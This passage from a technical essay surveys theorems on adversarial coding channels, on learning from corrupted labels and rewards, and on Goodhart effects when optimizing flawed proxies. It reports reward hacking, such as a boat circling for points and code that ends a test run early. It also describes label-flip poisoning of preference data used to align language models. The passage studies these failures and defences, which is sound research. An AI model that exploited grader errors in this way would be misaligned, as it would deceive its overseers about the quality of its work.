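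The one-bit result needs a randomized encoder, and without one the rate stays at 1 − 2p or lower. The sender randomly flips a vanishing fraction of its own bits. Each message divides the positions into groups in its own way, and the flips are more frequent in some groups than in others. When the receiver is left with two candidate messages, it checks which one's groups better match the pattern of flips. An adversary that is one bit behind can predict most of the word but not these flips, so it can't selectively remove the evidence.

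### Adversaries with a blurred view

A myopic adversary sees the whole word at once, but each bit of its copy is wrong with probability q. Dey, Jaggi and Langberg (2016), in *Sufficiently Myopic Adversaries are Blind*, proved that if q is larger than p, the capacity is 1 − H(p), the same as if the adversary saw nothing. If q is smaller than p, codes with one codeword per message do no better than against a full adversary.

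A working code must withstand every attack within the budget. In the second case, these include ignoring the noisy copy and flipping bits at random with probability q, so the receiver can recover the codeword through that much noise. The adversary's copy contains the same amount of noise, so the adversary can recover the codeword too.

When q is larger, a sender transmitting close to capacity sends more information than the adversary's copy can convey. Suppose p = 0.2, q = 0.25 and the sender puts 2,700 bits of message into a block of 10,000. The adversary's copy conveys at most 1,887 bits, which leaves about 2^813 codewords that fit it roughly equally well. Flips that would confuse the receiver about one of these codewords have little effect on nearly all the others.

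A sender transmitting little information would therefore be easier to attack, since the adversary could work out the codeword. The sender can prevent this by filling up the word with random bits. With enough of them, the adversary also learns nothing about the message. The highest rate at which this works is H(q) − H(p), or 0.089 in the example.

Dey, Jaggi and Langberg left open whether a randomized encoder would help with flips when q is smaller than p. Randomization can help with erasures. In a lecture, Sarwate identifies a range of p above one half in which randomized encoders achieve a positive rate but codes with one codeword per message do not.

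### Adversaries with limited computing power

Many harmful flip patterns exist that nobody could find in a reasonable time. Lipton recalls in *strong codes for weak channels* (2010) that he proposed limiting the channel's computing power almost twenty years earlier. His channel could see the whole word and run any polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the block length. The sender and receiver shared a short secret and used a pseudorandom generator to expand it into the bits needed for scrambling. If some polynomial-time adversary did more harm to this scheme than to truly random scrambling, its success would provide a fast test for telling the generator's output from coin flips, and no such test exists for a good generator.

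Micali and colleagues, in *Optimal Error Correction for Computationally Bounded Noise*, replaced the shared secret with a public key. The sender signs each message digitally before encoding it, and the receiver decodes to a short list and keeps the candidate with a valid signature. This gives a positive rate for any p below one half, so it passes the limit of 1/4. The imitation attack needs a second valid message to imitate, and an adversary that can't forge signatures doesn't have one. (It could reuse an old signed message, but the sender can prevent that by numbering them.)

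Without keys or shared secrets, the limit of 1/4 returns. Anyone can then encode a message of their own, so the imitation attack takes hardly any computation. Guruswami and Smith proved that no positive rate is possible above 1/4, even against very simple channels. They therefore settled for list decoding and built codes of rate close to 1 − H(p) against any channel that a circuit of a given polynomial size can compute.

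Shaltiel and Silbak showed that when p is below 1/4, the receiver can identify the single correct message at the same rate. At p = 1/4 the capacity drops abruptly from 0.189 to zero. Below 1/4, an adversary can't get halfway to a random codeword, because that codeword differs from the sender's in about half the positions. It would have to find an unusually close one. Such codewords exist at these rates, but Shaltiel and Silbak's code makes finding them infeasible for a circuit of the given size.

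Limiting the adversary's memory helps in the same way. Shaltiel and Silbak also list results for adversaries that read the codeword once, bit by bit, with somewhat less memory than the block length. Against these adversaries, the capacity stays at 1 − H(p) for p up to 1/4, while a causal adversary with unlimited memory starts to reduce it at p = 0.08.

These constructions resist the adversary because the encoder and decoder run for longer than the adversary is allowed to. Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, wanted a code with a fixed running time that resists every polynomial-time adversary. They let everyone, including the adversary, see a random seed that selects the code. Near p = 1/4 their codes have a rate of about 0.037, well below the 0.189 possible under random noise but above the zero that Hamming's model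 allows. The adversary must choose the message before it sees the seed. Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2025) removed that restriction in *Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions*.

Silbak and Wichs explain why some random choice is necessary. For any fixed code that exceeds the worst-case limits, there is a message and a pattern of flips that defeat it. Finding them may take an enormous search, but once someone has found them, an adversary with limited computing power can store and use them.

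### The models compared

The table gives the best possible rate in each model when the adversary may flip a fifth of the bits.

| What the adversary can do, and what the sender and receiver have | Best rate at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Random flips, no adversary | 0.278 |
| Sees everything; the receiver may return a short list | 0.278 |
| Sees everything; the sender and receiver share a secret | 0.278 |
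| Sees nothing of the transmitted word; randomized encoder | 0.278 |
| Sees past bits after a delay of a fixed fraction of the block; randomized encoder | 0.278 |
| Sees a copy with more than 20% of the bits wrong | 0.278 |
| Sees everything, with computing power below a known polynomial limit; randomized encoder | 0.278 |
| Sees past and present bits; randomized encoder | 0.176 |
| Sees a copy with less than 20% of the bits wrong; one codeword per message | between 0.029 and 0.081 |
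| Sees everything | between 0.029 and 0.081 |

Secrecy, randomization, limited search power and tolerance of ambiguity each recover much, and often all, of the rate lost to worst-case noise, but some help less than others as errors become more common. At p = 0.3, a shared secret, a short list or an oblivious adversary still allows a rate of 0.119, the same as random noise. The rate is zero in the causal model, and also when the adversary has limited computing power but there is no key. In every row, the rate depends on what the adversary can see and compute and on what the receiver has to deliver. It doesn't depend on the adversary's intent, so the same conditions can be checked for an optimizer with no hostile aim.

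## Theorems on learning from corrupted labels and rewards

When a system learns what people want, many labels, rewards or comparisons bear on the same underlying rule, so the feedback is partly redundant. Collecting more feedback usually removes the effect of random errors, but if the errors can depend on the true rule, some of the damage remains however much feedback there is.

### Random errors in labels

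Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs officer who learns to recognize smugglers while staff search every traveller. Sometimes a search misses contraband, or staff arrest an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in that traveller's luggage. In the mathematical version, examples come from a fixed distribution, and each label flips with probability p, independently of everything else.

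The learner's strategy is to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in a fraction d of cases. It disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p = p + d(1 − 2p).

The true rule is expected to disagree with a fraction p of the observed labels. Any rule with an error of at least ε is expected to disagree with at least p + ε(1 − 2p) of them. As long as p is below one half, the true rule has the lowest expected disagreement, and with enough examples the observed disagreement rates distinguish it from rules with an error of at least ε. If there are N candidate rules and the learner accepts a probability δ of failing, 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2p)²) examples are enough.

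To choose among 1,000 candidate rules with 99% confidence that the error is below 10%, the learner needs about 115 labels if none are wrong, 6,800 if a fifth are wrong and 61,000 if two fifths are wrong. The last requirement is nine times the one before it. The capacity of the binary symmetric channel falls by a similar factor, from 0.278 to 0.029, as the error rate rises from a fifth to two fifths. At an error rate of one half, each label is as likely to be wrong as right, so the labels contain no information.

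The result concerns only the amount of data needed. Angluin and Laird also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable.

### Malicious errors in labels

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a harsher model proposed by Leslie Valiant. Each time the learner asks for an example, an adversary supplies it with probability α. The adversary can invent both the example and its label, has unlimited computing power, and knows the true rule and the learning algorithm's internal state. If α is ε/(1 + ε) or more, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε, however many examples it gets. To guarantee an error below 10%, for instance, α must be below 1/11, or about 9.1%.

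The proof constructs two situations that the learner can't tell apart. In a simplified version, two candidate rules for judging answers agree on everything except partial refusals, which make up a tenth of all answers. One rule counts them as acceptable and the other doesn't. Every example the adversary supplies is a partial refusal with the wrong label. With α = 1/11, a sample of 1,100 examples contains on average 100 from the adversary and 1,000 genuine ones, of which 100 are partial refusals. The learner sees 100 partial refusals marked acceptable, 100 marked unacceptable, and 900 other answers, whichever rule is true. If it picks the wrong rule, it misjudges a tenth of all answers, and the sample gives it no way to tell which rule is wrong.

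Random flips at the same rate would mislabel only about ten of the 110 partial refusals in such a sample, so most of their labels would still be correct. The adversary does more damage because it uses all its flips on the partial refusals, the same strategy of concentrating errors that it used against the repetition code.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, consider an adversary that sees the whole data set before it picks which examples to corrupt. In the example above, this adversary needs to corrupt only 5% of the data, because it can flip the labels of half the partial refusals. The imitation attack on a channel likewise needs half as many flips when the adversary can see the bits. Against either this adversary or a malicious one, a learner with unlimited computing time can keep its error roughly proportional to the rate of corruption.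 But under a standard cryptographic assumption, even when the examples come from a known distribution, there are problems that an efficient algorithm can learn at some rate of malicious noise, but that no efficient algorithm can learn when an adversary that sees all the data corrupts examples at a thousandth of that rate.

Learning also takes many more examples as the malicious error rate approaches Kearns and Li's limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number needed grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the error rate and the limit, so halving Δ roughly quadruples this lower bound.

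Random errors aren't always mild, either. Kearns and Li proved that the limit of ε/(1 + ε) also applies to random misclassification if the learner sees only positive examples and doesn't know the exact error rate. The items wrongly labeled positive may all be of one kind, and without negative examples the learner can't find out that most items of that kind are actually negative. A system trained only on outputs a grader accepted is in a similar position.

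These guarantees measure error on the distribution that supplied the examples. Kearns and Li point out that a learner can ignore very rare cases, since they contribute almost nothing to this error. With malicious errors in 2% of the examples, a learner's error by this measure is little more than 8% at worst. But an agent that acts on what it has learned can choose which cases come up, so cases that were rare in the examples may matter a great deal.

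### Rewards that are wrong in some states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed such an agent. Their model starts from a Markov decision process, the standard description of reinforcement learning, which has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward between 0 and 1 in each state. They separate the true reward V(s) in state s from the observed reward U(s), and connect the two by a corruption function C:

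U(s) = C_s(V(s)).

The agent sees only U. In one example, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. On that loop, C turns a true reward of zero into a high observed reward, and elsewhere it leaves the reward unchanged.

An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment perfectly. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across the environments it might be in. Everitt and colleagues proved in a "no free lunch" theorem that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could have.

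The proof pairs each world with its mirror image. If a world has true reward V(s) and corruption function C_s(x), its mirror image has true reward 1 − V(s) and corruption function C_s(1 − x). The observed reward is the same in both, because C_s(1 − (1 − V(s))) = C_s(V(s)), so the agent behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most and m the least that any agent could collect in the original world. The most any agent could collect in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. Applying this to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

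Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower, where water may have short-circuited its sensor, and a reward of 0 in the kitchen. Spending 70% of its time in the shower means it loses 0.3 a step if the rewards are right and 0.7 if they are reversed. If it splits its time equally, it loses 0.5 either way, and no strategy has a better worst case.

Kearns and Li's proof and the argument that symmetrizable channels have no capacity have the same structure. Each shows that errors can make the evidence identical under two possible truths that call for different actions. Any procedure then does the same thing in both cases and fails in at least one, regardless of how much data or computing power it has. Moya and colleagues' theorem about graders that accept some wrong answers is another instance, and it involves no adversary. Everitt and colleagues' model has no adversary either, since its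 corruption function is a fixed feature of the environment, like a faulty sensor. Independent label flips at a rate below one half can't make the evidence identical if the learner sees both kinds of example, because the true rule always disagrees with the labels least.

The theorem is not surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward contains no information about the true one. Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. They also considered a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible worlds and updates them on what it observes. It maximizes expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence.

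The agent can still fail almost completely. When two of 100 possibly corrupt states are corrupt, its worst-case regret is 0.99 per step in the long run. Once it has visited every state, it learns nothing more, because each state gives the same reward on every visit. It then settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. But the same observations fit a world in which that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while the state with the lowest observed reward is also corrupt and has a true reward of 1.

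The theorem describes the worst world, not the typical one. The Bayesian agent does as well as any agent can on average over its own initial probabilities, so the result is most worrying when those probabilities are unreliable. In learning from labels, malicious errors in 2% of examples lower accuracy by a few percentage points, while corruption in 2% of states can make the agent lose 99% of the available reward. The agent picks one state and stays there, so its loss depends on whether that state is corrupt, and hardly at all on how many others are. Everitt and colleagues also studied quantilization, in which an agent picks at random among highly rewarded states. This limits the loss when corrupt states are much rarer than good ones.

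### Feedback from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the state corrupts the reward, the agent has no other evidence that the value is false. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can also learn the rewards of other states. For instance, a human supervisor might carefully evaluate a situation that the agent isn't in, or the agent might learn what people value from stories.

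Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and the observed rewards are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. An ordinary agent sees each state's reward only from that state, so it can't rule out that both true rewards are 0, or that both are 1. An agent with decoupled feedback can also observe each state's reward from the other state. If it observes the same rewards, 0 and 1, from both states, it can conclude that they are correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

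More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, provided it can observe each state's reward from more than 2q states or from one known to be safe. In the first case, it takes a majority vote, as in decoding a repetition code, with observations from different states in place of repeated bits. Once it has learned the reward function, its average regret tends to zero.

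The vote works if corruption depends on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about, as Everitt and colleagues assume. This assumption is reasonable for a broken sensor but fails for a supervisor who misjudges the same kind of output every time, because all the votes then contain the same error. Everitt and colleagues suggest that different assumptions would suit such mistakes better.

### Comparisons under attack

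Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the one they prefer. The usual model of these judgements, the Bradley–Terry model, treats them as random even without corruption. If the true rewards of two answers are a and b, the rater prefers the first with probability e^a/(e^a + e^b).

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider a learner that picks two options in each of T rounds and is told which one the rater prefers. An adversary sees the options and the true preference, and can flip up to C of the answers. Their algorithm has regret of order d√T + dC, where d is the number of features that describe an option, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on that order. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so flipping one answer in a thousand adds about as much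 regret as all the ordinary randomness, and flipping one in a hundred adds about ten times as much. If the adversary can flip a fixed fraction of the answers, the average regret per round never falls to zero. The algorithm also relies on an upper limit for C, and the guarantee no longer holds if the adversary exceeds it.

People tend to judge better with practice. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) asks whether this makes their errors easier to handle than an adversary's. In its model, errors may be systematic but shrink over time. The error in round t is at most about t^(ρ−1), so the errors over T rounds add up to at most about T^ρ. The regret is still at least of order √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. Earlier work had found the same order for arbitrary corruption with the same total, though for somewhat different problems. With ρ = 0.75 and a million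 rounds, the errors shrink to about 3% of their initial size, yet the regret is of order 32,000, compared with the 1,000 that √T alone would give. Cheng and colleagues call the usual proof of such bounds "masking", because the adversary makes one problem look like another with a different best option. The shrinking errors are too weak to do this completely, so Cheng and colleagues had to prove that small errors in every round add up to the same loss.

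Adding raters reduces only random error. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, model M sources of feedback, each of which may deviate from an ideal rater by up to ω in total over K rounds. The best achievable regret is of order √(K/M) + ω. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 50, going from one source to 100 reduces the first term from 100 to 10, but the second stays at 50. They also give an example in which a learner that pools all the comparisons as though they were unbiased has regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 for these numbers. To avoid this, their algorithm weights the comparisons.

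The contrast between random and chosen errors also appears when developers collect all the comparisons in advance. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analyze two common methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to the comparisons and optimizes against it, while direct preference optimization trains the language model on the comparisons directly. They assume that the reward is a linear function of known features. If labels flip at random with a known probability p, the loss from n comparisons is at most of order 1/((1 − 2p)√n), which approaches zero as n grows. If an adversary inspects the data and alters a fraction α of the labels, their bound has an extra term of order √α that doesn't depend on n. This term shrinks to order α if the data cover every direction in feature space well. These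 are upper bounds, but Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on α in the well-covered case is the best possible.

The two kinds of error also interact. A learner can correct for random flips by rescaling the labels. If each label flips with probability p = 0.2, the learner counts a label of 1 as 4/3 and a label of 0 as −1/3, which recovers the true label on average. If an adversary alters labels after the random flips, the rescaling magnifies its changes by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p), or 1.67 here. If the adversary acts before the random flips, its changes aren't magnified.

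An adversary can do more damage by choosing which comparisons to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, show that in a simple class of models, flipping a comparison shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The shift is larger when the two answers differ more. Both an attacker and a defender can therefore rank the comparisons by the size of this shift before training starts. The paper's main defence removes as many of the top-ranked comparisons as the attacker might have flipped. The remaining damage is bounded, but the bound grows with the fraction of flipped labels, and removing comparisons distorts training even when there has been no attack.

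The loss also depends on how well the comparisons cover the behaviour the trained system might adopt. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) let an adversary alter a fraction α of the comparisons, including the behaviour they describe. Their bound on the loss is close to order α if the data cover all behaviour evenly, and of order √α or α^(1/4) under weaker assumptions. Ignoring constants, altering 1% of the data gives bounds of about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. Where comparisons are scarce, a few altered ones can determine the estimated reward for a region of behaviour, and a system that optimizes this estimate may move into that region.

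## Theorems on optimizing a flawed proxy

An audit that samples outputs at random finds a grader's errors at the rate they occur. A search for high U finds them at a different rate, because it compares many options and keeps the one with the highest score. Overrated options are more likely to be kept than underrated ones, so even if the errors fell at random, they are no longer random among the options a search returns. The harm they do depends on how large they can get and whether they are related to V.

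### How a search finds rare errors

Suppose a grader scores 9,999 of every 10,000 options correctly but mistakenly gives the remaining one, which is worthless, the top score. A random pick hits the error with probability 0.0001. Best-of-10,000 misses it only if all 10,000 draws miss it, which has probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. It therefore returns the worthless option about 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 returns it almost every time.

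If the grader had instead given a good option the lowest score, a random pick would hit that error just as often, but best-of-n would almost never return the option, because searching for high scores favors false positives and screens out false negatives.

Errors that affect every option a little behave differently. Let U = V + X, where V and the error X are independent standard normal variables. The highest U among 1,000 draws averages about 4.6. V and X contribute equally to U's variation, so on average each supplies half of that score, about 2.3. Selecting by U therefore raises the average V from 0 to 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the search could select by V directly. With a million draws, the average V of the selected option reaches about 3.4, and it keeps rising as the number of draws grows.

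### The optimizer's curse

The illusory half of the score is an example of a general effect that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes for business decisions. Even if the estimate for each option is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

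The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), which replaced figures that were too low, the expected disappointment is 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The decision-maker starts with a probability distribution for the true values, combines it with each estimate, and ranks the options by the result. In the example with two normal distributions, this means halving every score, which predicts V correctly but doesn't change which option ranks first. The choice changes only if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one option has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4, and another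 has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected estimates are 0.6 and 1.6, so the option with the lower original estimate is the better choice.

The remedy is only as good as the assumed size of the errors. If X had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the right correction would be to divide by five, not two. Developers can measure typical errors on ordinary outputs, but the correction has to hold for extreme scores, where they have few measurements or none. (Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law.)

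### Limits on the worst error and on the average error

One kind of guarantee survives any amount of search. Suppose U is within ε of V for every option. Let a be the option with the highest U and b the option with the highest V. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

If no score under the proxy U is off by more than ε, maximizing U loses at most 2ε of true value. For example, with errors of at most 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, even if the search covers every option.

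A limit on the average error gives no such guarantee. In the example with one wrong score in 10,000, the average error is 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a thorough search loses all the value. A weaker guarantee does hold, but it decays as the search gets longer. The winner of best-of-n is one of n draws, so the probability that it has a given flaw is at most n times the probability for a single draw. A flaw with a frequency of 0.0001 therefore affects at most 1% of winners at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

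The 2ε guarantee requires a bound on the largest error, but auditing random outputs estimates only the average error. If a grader just accepts or rejects, a single false positive makes the largest error 1, and the guarantee rules nothing out. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed rewards are always within ε of true ones, but pointed out that all their examples violate this assumption, including the boat that circles in the lagoon.

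### Light and heavy tails

If the errors have no upper limit, the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise, it has a light tail. For example, the normal distribution has a light tail, while an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has a heavy-tailed distribution.

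Suppose V is a standard normal variable and U reaches 10. If the error is also standard normal, the most likely way for this to happen is for V and the error to each equal 5, which has a probability density proportional to e^−25. An error of 10 with V at 0 is far less likely, with a density proportional to e^−50. If the error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x³, it exceeds 10 with a probability of one in a thousand, so U can reach 10 without a high V. High scores then come almost entirely from the error.

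Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for independent V and X, using a search that accepts any option whose U exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and V a much lighter one, the average V of accepted options returns to the average across all options as the threshold rises. For a standard normal V and an error with a tail of 1/x³, V averages about 0.8 among options with U above 5, 0.15 above 20 and 0.03 above 100. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of accepted options grows without limit. When V and the error are both standard normal, V averages about 10 among options with U above 20.

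Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep outputs where the reward model is accurate. In their main results, Kwa and colleagues proved that if the rewards of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed, there are trained models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Such a model gives a small probability to outputs with enormous rewards and otherwise behaves like the original.

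With a tail of 1/x³, for example, producing outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average reward by at least 10 and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Producing outputs that score above a million in one case in 100,000 also raises it by at least 10, but takes only about 0.0003 nats. If rewards were standard normal, raising the average by 10 would take at least 50 nats. A small KL divergence limits changes in V if V has a light tail. With a standard normal V, 0.0003 nats can change its average by at most about 0.02. The average of U can therefore rise greatly while the average of V barely changes, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

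This part of the argument doesn't need V and X to be independent, but it proves only that such models exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty both U and the KL divergence would probably grow, so V could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed value. Once U is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises U while adding little KL divergence, whereas improving quality uses up the allowed divergence. They also proved that if V and X are independent, both have light tails and V has no upper limit, then V grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

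To find out which case applies in practice, they used open reward models to score 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings that the Starling reward model scores highly. The best string scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore seem to have light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings.

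V fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which light tails don't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on V. Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but capping causes its own errors if V has a heavy tail. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards has no reason to avoid very large losses.

### Errors that depend on V

Independence is a demanding assumption, and the obvious weaker one, that the error averages zero at every level of V, is not enough. Suppose V is standard normal and the grader is perfect except where V is between −2 and −1. There it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The grader is unbiased everywhere and its errors have light tails. Options scoring above 1 have an average V of about 1.3, so a mild search helps. For options scoring above 3 the average is 0.5, and for options scoring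 above 5 it is −1.3, well below that of a random pick. More than 99% of the options that score above 5 are poor ones that the grader happened to overrate, because truly excellent options are rarer than large errors. (Kwa and colleagues give a similar example with the noise between −1 and 1. They put the limit of V at 0, but it is 1, since the search still prefers the best of the noisy options.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and distinguish four outcomes as the threshold on U rises:

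- No Goodhart effect: U stays correlated with V among the selected options, and V goes to its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation disappears, but V still goes to its maximum.
- Weak: V stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: V goes to its minimum.

In the example with two independent normal distributions, the correlation between U and V is 0.71 over all options but only about 0.23 among options that score above 5. The average V of those options is still 2.7. Someone who checked only whether scores still track quality among the top-scoring outputs would see a warning sign even though no harm had occurred.

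Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that correlated normal variables also give the benign outcome, as long as V varies more than the error does. If V has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average V above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The condition on the variances is essential. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the error has a larger variance than V and tends to be high when V is low. The factor is then −0.25, so V falls steadily as U rises, even though nothing in this case has a heavy tail.

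Their example of the strong outcome has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when V is small. V is never negative and averages 1 overall. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², options scoring above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, that average is about 0.000001. Without independence, a lighter tail can therefore make the result worse, because a large error is then stronger evidence that V is small.

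Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from such results that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimization. They argue that developers need a limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems support the claim about locating the breaking point better than the claim about the default. In the example with noise between −2 and −1, V averages 1.3 at one threshold and −1.3 at another because of errors that a check of ordinary scores would hardly detect. But the theorems show which couplings between V and the error cause V to collapse, not how common those couplings are.

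### Why V can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of Goodhart's law for reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and actions. The paper represents an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The achievable behaviours form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the agent's total reward is its position along that direction.

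Suppose a system writes answers using x useful details and y lines of padding, with U = x + y and V = x − y/2. Only 10 useful details are available, and an answer has room for 30 lines of padding. Starting from an empty answer, the fastest way to raise U is to add both at the same rate. V rises too, reaching 5 when x and y are both 10. The useful details have then run out, so the system can raise U further only by adding padding. When y reaches 30, U is 40 and V is −5.

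The direction of U and its angle with V stayed the same throughout, but the available moves changed. While the path is not touching a wall, V is sure to rise as long as the angle between U and V is less than 90 degrees. Each wall turns the path, and the turns get less favourable because the gain in U per unit of distance can only fall along the way. V is therefore more likely to drop under more optimization pressure, and also when the angle between U and V is larger.

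Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various angles from them. V first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so a flawed proxy doesn't always lead to a drop.

Their explanation also provides a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the angle between U and V is at most θ, training should stop when the gain in U per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the vector U. Past that point, further training would lower some possible V within that angle. In the example, the angle is about 72 degrees, so the minimum gain is 1.34. The gain is 1.41 before the wall and 1 after it, so training stops at the wall, where V is highest.

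The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops to guard against the worst possible V, even if the actual V would have kept rising. If padding were as valuable as details, stopping at the wall would give up half of the achievable value. If the designer wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40 degrees, the minimum gain would be 0.91 and training would continue past the wall until V reached −5.

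### Chance, a maximizer and an adversary

This example shows how close a maximizer of U is to an adversary that wants V to be low. There are 10,000 options, with V evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The grader scores 9,990 of them correctly and gives the other ten a score above 1. The table compares the average V from different ways of choosing, depending on where those ten errors fall. With a perfect grader, a maximizer would get a V of 1.

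| Who chooses | Ten errors at random | Errors on the ten worst options |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximizer of U | 0.50 | about 0 |
| Adversary that needs a top score | 0.09 | 0 |
| Adversary that can choose any option | 0 | 0 |

A random pick has a 0.1% chance of landing on an error, while the maximizer and the adversary that needs a top score land on one every time. The maximizer is equally likely to pick any of the ten errors, so its expected V is their average, whereas the adversary picks the worst. When the errors fall at random, the maximizer does no worse on average than a random pick, but it loses everything that optimization should have gained.

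A proxy maximizer and an adversary become indistinguishable if all the overrated options are worthless. This is plausible for an exploitable error, such as the line of code that ends a test run early. In the example with independent normal errors, their results differ widely. With 1,000 draws to choose from, a random choice has an average V of 0, the maximizer's choice 2.3 and an adversary's choice −3.2.

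The maximizer's result depends on the true value of the most overrated options, about which a grader's average accuracy gives little information. Unlike an adversarial channel, the maximizer doesn't look for the errors that harm V most.

### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilization weakens the search on purpose. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent visits every state, and then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose q of the N states are corrupt, and at most a fraction δ of all states have a true reward below δ, for every δ. The best threshold is then δ = 1 − √(q/N), and the average regret per step is at most

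1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

With ten corrupt states in 10,000, the threshold is 0.968. At least 316 states reach it, at most ten of those are corrupt, and the others have a true reward of at least 0.968. The regret is therefore at most about 0.06, wherever the errors are. In the example with 10,000 options, the quantilizer gets an average V of about 0.97 if the errors fall at random and 0.95 if they fall on the worst options, while the maximizer gets 0.50 and about 0, respectively. With a perfect grader, the quantilizer would get 0.98, only slightly less than the maximizer's 1.

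Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on randomly ordered lists but slow on a few particular orderings. Programmers often shuffle the list first so that no ordering is reliably slow. Shuffling would be pointless if the lists were already in random order. Randomizing an agent's choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers. For the same reason, the secret shuffle protects a message from an adversary who can see the whole transmission.

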